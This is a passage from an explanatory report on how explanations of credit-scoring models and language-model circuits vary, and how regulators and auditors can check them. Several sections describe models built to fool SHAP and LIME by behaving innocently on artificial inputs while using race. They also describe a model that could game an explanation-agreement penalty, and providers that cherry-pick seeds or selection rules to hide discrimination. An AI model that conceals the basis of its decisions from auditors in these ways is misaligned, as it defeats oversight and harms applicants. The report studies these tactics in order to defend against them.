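More computation can remove this source of disagreement. The credit dataset has ten features, so there are 1,024 combinations of known and missing features. With 100 background records, one explanation takes up to 102,400 evaluations of the model. Using all 36,000 training records raises that to nearly 37 million, but the result is exact for that background and no longer depends on a random sample.

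### Why agreement is not accuracy

Summarising the training data as 100 typical records stabilises SHAP with less computation. The runs became much more consistent, but their scores moved away from those computed with the full data. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, 89% of the summarised runs had a top three that differed notably from the full-data top three, compared with 6% of runs that used random samples. The summary defines a different background, so its scores may be correct for that background. But an overseer who judged the methods by consistency alone would prefer the one whose scores were furthest from the full-data scores.

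The same concern applies to training a model so that explanation methods agree about it, for example by penalising differences between two methods' scores. This could be useful if it leads to a simpler model. For a linear model with no constant term, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline agree exactly.

However, the penalty rewards agreement between methods, whatever its cause. Like the models built to fool SHAP and LIME, a model could avoid the penalty by behaving simply on artificial inputs while using race to decide real cases. Two methods that share a badly chosen baseline can also both show that sex has no effect, even when the model uses it. An overseer would still need to test the trained model directly.

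### Circuits are also claims about what is enough

Some analysts look for explanations inside the network instead of in its inputs. A circuit in a language model consists of some of the model's components and some of the connections that carry signals between them. These components include *attention heads*, which move information between words.

An analyst can test whether a circuit produces a given behaviour by replacing the signals outside it, perhaps with their average values or with signals from a different prompt, and checking whether the behaviour remains. A circuit that passes is like a sufficient reason made of internal parts, but the test covers only the replacements the analyst tried.

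Several circuits can pass the same test for the same reason that one decision can have several minimal reasons. Suppose a network has two internal units that both detect a high credit score, and it approves a loan if either is active. If the analyst switches off everything outside the circuit, either unit is enough for approval, so each is a minimal circuit on its own. If the analyst instead replaces the signals outside the circuit with those from another approved applicant, the network approves the loan even when the circuit contains neither unit.

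Méloux and colleagues (2025) concluded that a behaviour can have more than one explanation under the field's own criteria. Mahale (2026) builds on this work in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measuring how much the multiplicity matters when a provider files a circuit as evidence with a regulator, as it might under the EU AI Act.

### One behaviour under 15,840 analysis settings

Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on a standard test called indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, 12 other processing blocks and 32,491 connections.

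An analyst who searches for the circuit behind this behaviour must make seven choices. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. The table gives the number of options for each choice, and the last column shows how often two analyses that used the same option still led to different statements.

| Choice | Options | Pairs that still differed |
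|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging circuits | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to replace signals outside the circuit | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective that guides the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt that supplies replacement signals | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random selection of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The plan contained 18,480 combinations, but every run with one search objective crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was small, medium or large (labelled "sparse", "moderate" or "distributed").

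Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale considers these two contradictory.

Both statements may be true. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the "early" statement, while about a third of all the circuits had only ten connections. The model could depend most heavily on a few late connections and also need thousands of earlier ones.

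Circuit size also affects the finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 18% of pairs consist of a circuit with ten connections and one with 10,000. Even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one, they share only 0.1% of their combined connections.

Mahale therefore compared circuits of equal size. The rate at which their statements differed fell to 27.5%, or 27.1% if the statements named only the layers. These averages include the largest circuits, whose statements never differed. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size. Differences in size inflate the headline figure, but much of the disagreement is real.

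At equal sizes, randomly chosen circuits produced different statements 42.3% of the time, so the discovered circuits were more stable overall. This advantage came from circuits with up to 200 connections. With 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more stable because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement.

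### Whether the circuits do the same thing

Different circuits might still be interchangeable. Mahale cites Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026), who found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. If that were true here, the choice of circuit would matter less.

To check, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits matched, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 60% of prompts, but nearly all of this agreement was coincidence. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still match on about 90% of prompts. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015 overall and no higher than 0.05 at any circuit size.

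This is good evidence against interchangeable circuits, but at some sizes the circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts. A circuit that fails half the time does not reproduce the model's behaviour, so part of the disagreement may come from poor explanations rather than from several equally good ones.

The metrics also measure different things. *Sufficiency* measures how well the model performs with only the circuit intact, while *comprehensiveness* measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. They are roughly analogous to sufficient and contrastive reasons, which can contain different features. Comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the circuits in the results because the threshold rule discarded many more circuits under the other metrics. As with attribution scores, some analysts who seem to disagree are measuring different quantities. The choice of metric can't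 explain all the disagreement, since 59.4% of pairs still differed when they used the same metric.

### A test for filing circuit evidence

Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if enough reasonable analyses lead to it. The provider lists the options that a competent analyst could defend for each choice, runs the combinations and uses a fixed program to turn the circuits into statements. If $\pi^*$ is the share of the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the tolerance for disagreement, the evidence is acceptable when

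$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement needs a share of at least 80%. In the GPT-2 experiment, its share was 41.1%. Even the vaguest statement Mahale tested, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

With this test, the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. But the provider still chooses which settings to list and writes the statement, so it could pass by leaving out settings that give awkward results or by filing a statement so general that every circuit supports it.

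Passing also does not show that a statement is true. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would pass with a perfect score, because they all produce the same statement.

A true statement can also fail the test. For the loan approval, a random deletion order yields {credit} and {balance} only about 42% of the time each, so both would fail at a 20% tolerance, although each is provably enough for the decision. The test is therefore most useful for showing how much a result depends on the analyst, and an overseer needs separate evidence that the circuit is faithful.

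Mahale's figures come from one small, old model, one task and one software library, which lacks at least one defensible way of replacing signals. Mahale has planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, another small model with a different architecture, and has fixed in advance what would count as a successful replication. Larger models have more components and therefore more possible circuits, but Mahale does not predict whether analysts would disagree more or less about these models.

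## When many equally accurate models give different explanations

Before a lender has any decisions to explain, it has to choose a model, and several candidates are often about equally accurate. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as a reference model $f_0$, usually the best one found:

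$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \text{err}(f) \le \text{err}(f_0) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\text{err}$ is the share of wrong decisions on test data, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Definitions vary, so somebody has to decide which models count as equally good. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, multiply the best model's error by $1+\epsilon$ instead of adding $\epsilon$ to it. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the formula above allows error rates up to 15%, while theirs allows up to 10.5%.

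### One decision, four rules

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers:

| Credit score over 700 | Balance over 50,000 | Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 38 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| No | No | 50 | 4 |

A rule that looks only at credit makes 89 correct decisions about these people, and so does a rule that looks only at balance. Both rules approve a new applicant with a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000, but for different reasons. Two other simple rules do about as well and also approve the applicant:

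| Rule for approval | Correct decisions | Minimal reasons for approving the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit over 700 | 89 | {credit} |
| Balance over 50,000 | 89 | {balance} |
| Either | 90 | {credit}; {balance} |
| Both | 88 | {credit, balance} |

With the "either" rule as the reference, a tolerance of one percentage point admits the credit rule and the balance rule, while two points admits all four rules.

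The "either" rule gives two minimal reasons for the approval, and both are true. The credit rule and the balance rule each give only one, and each rule's reason is false for the other. For example, a lender that uses the credit rule would refuse someone with a balance of 60,000 and a credit score of 600, so {balance} is a false explanation of its decisions.

### Which questions other models can answer

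If the applicant asks why the lender approved the loan, only the lender's own model matters. A lender that uses the credit rule should answer {credit}, and that answer is true even though a balance rule is equally accurate.

Other models are evidence when the question is whether the lender needed credit scores to decide well. Here it didn't, because the balance rule is just as accurate without them. Other models are also evidence about whether the lender should have chosen this one. If one model uses a protected feature and an equally accurate one doesn't, the lender can't cite accuracy as a reason for using that feature.

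An overseer can show that a feature is dispensable by finding one model in the Rashomon set that does not use it. Showing that a feature is necessary is harder, because the overseer has to establish that every model in the set uses it, and the set is usually too large to search. Li and colleagues note that with only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than $9.3 \times 10^{20}$ possible decision trees of depth four.

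Two features can also be dispensable individually but not together. The lender can do without credit or without balance, but if it ignores both, its best option is to refuse everyone, which gives only 52 correct decisions. An overseer who tested one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the lender needed neither.

### How much explanations vary in practice

*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022), an early study of this problem, used three public datasets on missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. For each dataset, the researchers trained 1,224 models, using 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, and kept the best 3%, or 36 models. They also trained the best combination another 100 times, changing only the random seed.

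They then calculated Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, for the same 1,000 applicants under every model. They used the same background records and random samples each time, so the differences came from the models and not from SHAP's instability.

The table shows how often two models from the same group gave explanations with different top three features, counting a change in a feature's direction as a difference. It also shows how often the explanations contradicted each other, meaning that a top-three feature in one had the opposite direction in the other.

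| Dataset | 36 best models: different | Contradictory | 100 reseeded models: different | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 79.4% | 36.5% | 51.1% | 2.3% |
| Loan delinquency | 59.9% | 11.1% | 35.6% | 2.4% |
| Insurance claims | 76.6% | 13.0% | 43.4% | 0.2% |

It isn't always serious when equally accurate models give different top three features, because two features with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. It is worse when the models disagree about whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. An applicant might learn that their existing credit lines counted against them, although an equally good model would have counted the same credit lines in their favour.

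Contradictions were much rarer among the reseeded models. The 36 best models varied in type and settings, and each was trained on a different random portion of the data, so the study doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

The models gave the same decision far more often than the same explanation. When the lender or insurer accepted half of all applicants, two models gave different decisions only 4% to 13% of the time, so most pairs with different explanations must have reached the same decision.

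Disagreement about an applicant's risk also did not reliably indicate disagreement about the reasons. These disagreements were almost unrelated on two of the datasets, but on the loan delinquency data, explanations agreed somewhat less when predictions were more uncertain.

Correlated features help explain how accurate models can give contradictory explanations. Suppose credit and balance, measured relative to the average applicant, are almost always equal. A model that scores applicants as 0.5 × credit + 0.5 × balance will give nearly the same results as one that uses 1.5 × credit − 0.5 × balance. An applicant who is one point above average on both gets a total of 1 from either model, but balance contributes +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Brunet and colleagues show that, for linear models, stronger correlation between two features widens the range of weights that a near-best model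 can give them.

Later research has found similar conflicts. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and found several studies in which models from the same Rashomon set gave conflicting attribution scores. Counterfactual explanations from one model also often failed under another. For example, a lender that uses the credit rule might tell a refused applicant to raise their credit score above 700. If the lender switches to the balance rule before the applicant returns, the higher score won't help.

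The review also distinguishes between intentional, conventional, and arbitrary choices that lead a developer to one model over another. Using a simpler model so that people can understand it is an intentional choice, while the random seed is arbitrary. If an overseer asks why the lender chose this model, the lender can give a reason for an intentional choice but not for a random seed.

### Searching for models that explain differently

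Retraining a model 100 times takes a lot of computation, and many of the new models may give similar explanations. Li and colleagues therefore look for a small set of accurate models whose attributions differ. They put an extra layer in front of an existing model to alter its inputs, so that each setting of the layer acts as a different model. They keep settings whose error stays within the tolerance and try to avoid those that repeat an attribution they already have.

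Li, Deng and Barnard tested the method on one artificial task and five real datasets in the version they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. The method found a range of attributions similar to or wider than that found by exhaustive methods, using up to about 100 times fewer models.

This method is useful for finding out whether a lender could do without a feature, since one suitable model is enough to show that it could. But the results don't show how common each explanation is. The method deliberately looks for variety, so an unusual explanation may be as prominent as one that nearly every developer would get. The percentages Brunet and colleagues report are better evidence of what a typical change of model would do.

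### False explanations that score well

Comparing models by their explanations works only if the explanations are true. SHAP and LIME can give false ones, as they did for the models described earlier that were built to fool them. Such a model belongs to the same Rashomon set as an openly discriminatory one, because the two differ only on artificial inputs.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested whether measures of explanation quality would detect the deception. They wrote true explanations, which ranked the protected feature first, and false ones, which ranked a harmless feature first. They scored both on ten deceptive models trained on credit and crime data.

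One common measure alters the top-ranked feature and records how much the output changes. For three of the ten models, it did not rank the true explanation above the false one. Another measure alters the low-ranked features and gives better scores to explanations for which the output changes little. It failed in the same way for seven models. On one model trained on the Compas data, altering race changed the output by 0.006 on average, while altering the harmless feature changed it by 0.035, so the false explanation scored better. Both measures test the model on artificial inputs, as SHAP and LIME do, so the same trick works on them.

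Their own measure, AXE, uses only real records. For each person, it takes the top features in the explanation and finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision about that person from the model's decisions about these neighbours. An explanation scores well if the predictions are usually right. AXE scored the true explanation higher than the false one for all ten models. On the Compas model above, the true explanation scored 0.97 and the false one 0.76.

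Another common approach compares each explanation with an ideal answer, such as the features an expert considers important. This can't reveal differences between models if the ideal answer is the same for all of them. For example, if the expert's answer for the approved applicant is "credit", then "credit" gets full marks as an explanation of the balance rule, even though that rule ignores credit, and the true explanation, "balance", gets none.

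Using the model's own weights as the ideal answer solves only part of the problem. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The usual comparisons check only the order and direction of the features, so an explanation that rates them 0.6 and 0.4 gets a perfect score. It would get the same score if the model's weights were 0.99 and 0.01, even though that model barely uses the second feature.

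AXE has a weakness too, because it rewards features that predict a decision even if the model doesn't use them. Suppose the lender uses the credit rule, and its records show only whether each borrower's credit and balance were high or low. The rule approves 40 of the 45 borrowers with high balances and refuses 50 of the 55 with low balances, so balance predicts 90 of the 100 decisions. AXE would still score the true explanation higher, because credit predicts all 100, but the two would tie if high credit and high balances always went together. An auditor can find out which feature the model uses by changing one and running the model again.

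### When disagreement is a ground for contesting a decision

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people challenge bad decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that an explanation which conflicts with common sense is not enough to overturn a decision. They call a loan decision correct if it follows from applying the lender's own threshold to the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the recorded features.

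In one example, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely. If they are right, the model is wrong about at least one of the two amounts, but the explanation doesn't show which. If the applicant was unlikely to repay either amount, the refusal was correct and approving the larger request would have been the mistake.

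They prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, the sampling method that looks for sufficient sets of features. In each case, a conflict with a correct intuition proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. The exception is a correct rule that people like this applicant should get the loan, which proves that the refusal is wrong without the applicant needing an explanation of the model.

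Freiesleben and colleagues regard disagreement among equally valid models as stronger evidence. Suppose a share $a$ of these models would approve an applicant and the rest would refuse. If approval is correct, the models that refuse are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the models that approve are wrong. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about this applicant with probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(a,\, 1-a)$$

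If 30 of 100 models would approve, the probability is at least 30%.

The result assumes that the applicant's recorded features are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its chosen model. Many lenders could dispute the second assumption, for instance because their model is easier to inspect. The models in the comparison must also be drawn at random, independently of the applicant, because a party that chooses among equally accurate models can favour its own interest. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examines this risk for models used as explanations.

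The bound is also easy to misread. It gives the chance of error before the lender picks a model. Once the lender has picked one of the 70 models that refuse, the split does not give the probability that the refusal is wrong. If the applicant is a bad risk, all 70 refusals are correct.

Disagreement between equally accurate rules is a good reason to review a refusal, but the reviewer needs evidence about the applicant to decide whether to reverse it. In the lender's records, the credit rule and the balance rule disagree about ten borrowers, six of whom repaid. Approving everyone whom either rule would approve would raise the number of correct decisions from 89 to 90. But if only four of the ten had repaid, two approved by each rule, each rule would still make 89 correct decisions, and approving all ten would lower the number to 88.

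Disagreement about explanations alone doesn't support this argument. If every model refuses an applicant but for different reasons, the lender may have been able to reach the same decision without the reason it gave. However, because the models agree on the decision, the lower bound on the chance of error is zero.

The lender can also reply that it has to use some model. Whichever one it chooses, some people would have done better under another, so disagreement between models can't invalidate every decision it affects. Freiesleben and colleagues address a related objection, that training and checking several models is expensive. They argue that the right to contest a decision may mean little without evidence from those models, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. This answers the objection about cost, but not the first one, because the lender still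 has to choose a model.

One arbitrary model doesn't have to decide the difficult cases. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that finds cases where models disagree substantially and moves the models' predictions closer together. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* recommends telling people whether their outcome was stable across models, so they know which decisions are worth contesting.

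### Auditing with a small group of models

A lender could also send the doubtful cases to a person. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested how many models this requires. For each task, they trained 100 language models whose error was within three percentage points of the best, then drew groups of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 30.

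For each case, they averaged the group's predicted probabilities and measured how far the average was from 50%. To get a score, they then subtracted how far the models' predictions moved on average when the input changed slightly. If three models predict 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80%, which is 30 points from 50%. If small changes to the input move the predictions by 5 points on average, the score is 25. Cases that score below a set threshold go to a human reviewer.

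On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, about 40% of a single model's mistakes escaped review. That fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Adding models beyond about ten helped little, so a lender might get much of the benefit without training many.

All the models for a task started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds, so they may have agreed more than independently designed models would. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that models can all agree on a wrong answer, which could then pass the check. They tested only predictions, so an overseer who wants to know whether the reasons are stable would also have to compare the models' explanations, since Brunet and colleagues found that models often agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it.

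## Rules and procedures for deciding what is disclosed

Laws in the European Union and the United States already require lenders to explain some of their decisions. These laws differ in how much choice they leave a lender who has several true explanations, but none removes that choice.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person harmed by a decision based on one of these systems has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, even if another company developed the system.

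Article 86 doesn't specify how to choose the main elements. For example, a lender might accept anyone with a high income and any man with a permanent job. If it refuses a woman with a low income and a temporary job, the refusal has two minimal reasons, {low income, temporary job} and {low income, woman}. The lender could give her only the first without saying anything false.

The Act also requires developers to enable the people who supervise a system to interpret its output correctly and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under point 2 of the Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation must cover the system's general logic, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the relevance of different parameters, and the technical measures that help users interpret the output. A regulator could reasonably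 count the selection rule as a key design choice, but the annex doesn't mention it.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Article 14 and the documentation duty will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless it gives another date, and it gives none for Article 86. But the article's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. Even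 after that date, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

### The Court of Justice on automated credit checks

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For some fully automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

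The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and a decision usually has several. The court didn't say which one a company should give. The word "actually" excludes explanations that misdescribe the model, but it doesn't help a company choose between accurate ones.

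The judgment also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official could therefore examine explanations that the applicant never receives.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

US law is more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the rule.

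The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons a lender discloses to be factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if applicants may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of a car's age. This prevents a lender from replacing an odd reason with a more plausible one. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help.

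The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons in a scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 on factor A and 10 on factor B:

| | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 10 | 10 |
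| Average for applicants who only just passed | 20 | 15 |
| Shortfall by the first method | **10** | 5 |
| Average for all applicants | 22 | 30 |
| Shortfall by the second method | 12 | **20** |

The first method ranks A highest, and the second ranks B highest. A notice with room for four reasons might list both. With a longer scorecard, though, a factor could be in the top four by one method but not by the other.

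These shortfalls are attribution scores. When a scorecard adds up points, a factor's shortfall is its Shapley value with the sign reversed, measured against the chosen group of applicants. The two methods therefore differ only in their baseline. Koenen and Wright found that the choice of baseline accounts for much of the disagreement between attribution methods.

The difference can matter to the applicant. If A and B are the only factors and the pass mark is 34, the applicant has 20 points. Raising A to the average for people who just passed would bring the total to 30, still below the pass mark, while raising B to the average for all applicants would bring it to 40. An applicant who saw only the first method's top reason might work on the wrong factor.

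The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. Since the two can produce different reasons, lenders have considerable freedom over which reasons they disclose. The ban on omitting a principal reason doesn't remove that freedom, because the lender's method determines which reasons are principal.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that this kind of freedom gives decision makers unchecked power. Principal reasons and counterfactuals highlight some features and withhold others, so whoever picks the features also decides what the applicant can learn and act on. The paper also questions whether the distribution of the data is enough to put different features on a common scale. Both of the CFPB's methods use the distribution this way.

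The duty to give reasons survived a major revision of Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB's summary of the changes covers other matters, including the removal of liability for "disparate impact", where a neutral rule harms one group more than another. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that lenders remain liable if they intentionally use a neutral feature as a proxy for a protected one. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. If they do, a stated reason such as a postcode will be weaker evidence of illegal discrimination than before, because it doesn't show why the lender used the postcode.

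Regulation B and Article 86 give explanations only to people who receive an unfavorable decision. A man with a high income and a permanent job whose loan is approved therefore gets no explanation, even though {man, permanent job} is a valid reason for the approval and proves that the model discriminates. An auditor who relied on refusal notices could be sure of finding the bias only in a notice sent to a woman with a low income and a permanent job.

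### Fixing the selection rule in advance

A provider can give up some of its freedom by committing to a selection rule before it sees the decisions. For minimal reasons, a complete rule would have to specify:

- the exact version of the model, the list of features and the range over which they can vary
- the deletion order, or the random seed that generates it
- the verifier, the limit on its computation, and what happens to a feature when a check doesn't finish
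- a way to break ties, if the provider promises a smallest reason

If any of these is missing, the provider can still choose which explanation to show. For example, a provider that promises to show a smallest reason for the original loan approval can show either {credit} or {balance}. Adding the rule "whichever feature comes first on the form" removes that choice. This tie-break is arbitrary, but Hinns and colleagues point out that frequent ties are a sign that the main ranking is too weak.

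When the lender chooses a ranking rule matters as much as how detailed the rule is. In another of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The counterfactual with the fewest changes is that she would have been accepted as a man earning €28,000. The lender doesn't want to mention gender, so it looks for a respectable ranking that puts a different counterfactual first. If it rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measures straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual is that she earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is 31. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the one that mentions gender. The lender shows her the closer one and announces that it always ranks by distance. An auditor who checks the explanation against the announced rule will find nothing wrong.

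Mahale's circuit study provides an example of a stricter commitment. Before the main experiment, Mahale filed the analysis plan with a fixed date and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale recorded later departures from the plan in a log that allowed additions but no edits, noting whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result. A lender could deposit its selection rule with a regulator in the same way, although this proposal has not been tested as an audit procedure.

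A provider that chooses its own random seeds can rerun the search until it gets the explanation it prefers. For the man with a high income and a permanent job, a random deletion order gives {man, permanent job} one time in three, when the program tries removing income first, and {high income} otherwise. Within three attempts, the provider has a 96% chance of getting {high income}. The overseer can prevent this by supplying the seeds after the provider has filed everything else. With an independent order for each of ten such applicants, there is a 98% chance that at least one explanation mentions sex.

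A provider can fully keep its commitment to a rule and still have chosen that rule because of what it will hide. For example, "Always try removing sex first" is a complete rule that anyone can reproduce, and it keeps sex out of explanations whenever possible. The rule also doesn't restrict which of several equally accurate models the provider deploys.

A regulator that writes the rule itself also has to know which analysis choices matter. In Mahale's experiment, the method for replacing signals and the type of altered prompt together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for less than 1%. But fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the final statements far more than fixing the replacement method did, so a regulator that looked only at the circuits would have standardised the wrong choice.

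### Questions set by the overseer

The overseer can avoid much of this by asking a question with only one correct answer, such as whether the features outside a given set guarantee the decision.

Suppose the set contains the protected features. A verifier can then test the decision for bias with one query, however many minimal reasons there are. It keeps every other feature fixed and looks for a change to the protected ones that alters the decision. If it finds such a change, it returns an example of a person whom the model would have treated differently. If no such change exists, the decision is unbiased and, as Darwiche and Hirth proved, has a minimal reason without protected features.

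The query is often easy to answer because few features can vary. If the protected features are sex, recorded with two values, and age in whole years from 18 to 80, there are only 126 combinations. An auditor could run the model on all of them without a verifier.

The same test makes the rule "always try removing protected features first" useful. The program will remove all of them exactly when the other features guarantee the decision, so if the provider used this order and every check finished, a protected feature that remains in the explanation proves that the decision was biased. With another order, a protected feature can remain even if the decision was unbiased. For example, the man with a high income and a permanent job can be given {man, permanent job} although his acceptance was unbiased. A valid reason without protected features proves that a decision was unbiased, regardless of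 the order used.

An overseer can also check whether a disclosed minimal reason is the only one. For each feature in the reason, the overseer checks whether all the other features of the input would guarantee the decision without it. If they never would, every minimal reason must include all the features in the disclosed one. No minimal reason can contain another, so the disclosed reason is the only one. If the decision is still guaranteed without one of the features, there is another minimal reason that leaves that feature out.

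A 30-year-old with a credit score of 650 and a balance of 40,000 was refused a car loan because of {purpose, credit, balance}. Changing any one of these features alone could have led to approval, so this is the only minimal reason. The approved applicant who was told {age, purpose} would have been approved at any age, so the lender could have given a different reason. Checking whether a disclosed reason is the only minimal one takes one query per feature in it, with each query varying only that feature. The check requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant usually doesn't have.

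It is harder to determine whether *any* minimal reason contains a particular feature. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2023) study this problem, called feature relevancy, in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. They prove how hard it is for several kinds of classifier and give algorithms for two of them.

A "yes" is easy to check with two queries once someone has found a set of features that guarantees the decision but no longer does so without the feature in question. Removing unneeded features from that set will always leave a minimal reason that includes the feature. For the man with a high income, {man, permanent job} is such a set, because a permanent job alone does not guarantee the decision.

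A "no" means that no such set exists. With 21 features, 1,048,576 sets contain the feature in question. A good algorithm won't have to test them all, but no known method is always fast for every model. If the search stops before it finds a reason that mentions sex or rules one out, the overseer should record the answer as unknown. It is also risky to leave the search to a provider that would prefer not to find anything.

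To check the model as a whole, an auditor can search, as PyFair does, for two applicants who differ only in protected features but get different decisions. This is much harder than checking one decision, but a proof that no such pair exists covers every decision within the range checked.

Questions like these have a practical advantage when a model is a trade secret, because a "yes" or "no" reveals much less than a list of reasons. But the overseer needs the power to ask them. For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amending regulation lets the office appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access and explanations. Companies can also face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. If the office asks a lender for all the reasons for a decision and the lender gives only one, its reply is incomplete, even though showing one reason may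 otherwise break no rule.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

No single explanation suits every overseer. The table matches four purposes to what a provider could show.

| Purpose | What to show | Argument | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one decision for discrimination | Whether the unprotected features guarantee the decision and, if not, an example of someone treated differently | The provider's choice of reason can't affect the answer | The link to discrimination is proved, and verifiers can answer the question for small networks. Making it a routine disclosure is a proposal. |
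| Check the model for discrimination | A pair of applicants who differ only in protected features but get different decisions, or a proof that there is none. Failing that, any reasons that include protected features, for approvals as well as refusals | One pair or one such reason is proof, while many unbiased decisions may reveal nothing | The link is proved, and PyFair searches neural networks for such pairs. Disclosing reasons for approvals is a proposal. |
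| Help the person affected | A few changes that the person could make and that would reverse the decision, with the result of the discrimination check | A reason for a refusal shows what was enough to refuse, but not what would lead to approval | The Court of Justice accepts that this kind of explanation may be enough. The method for choosing the changes, and adding the check, are proposals. |
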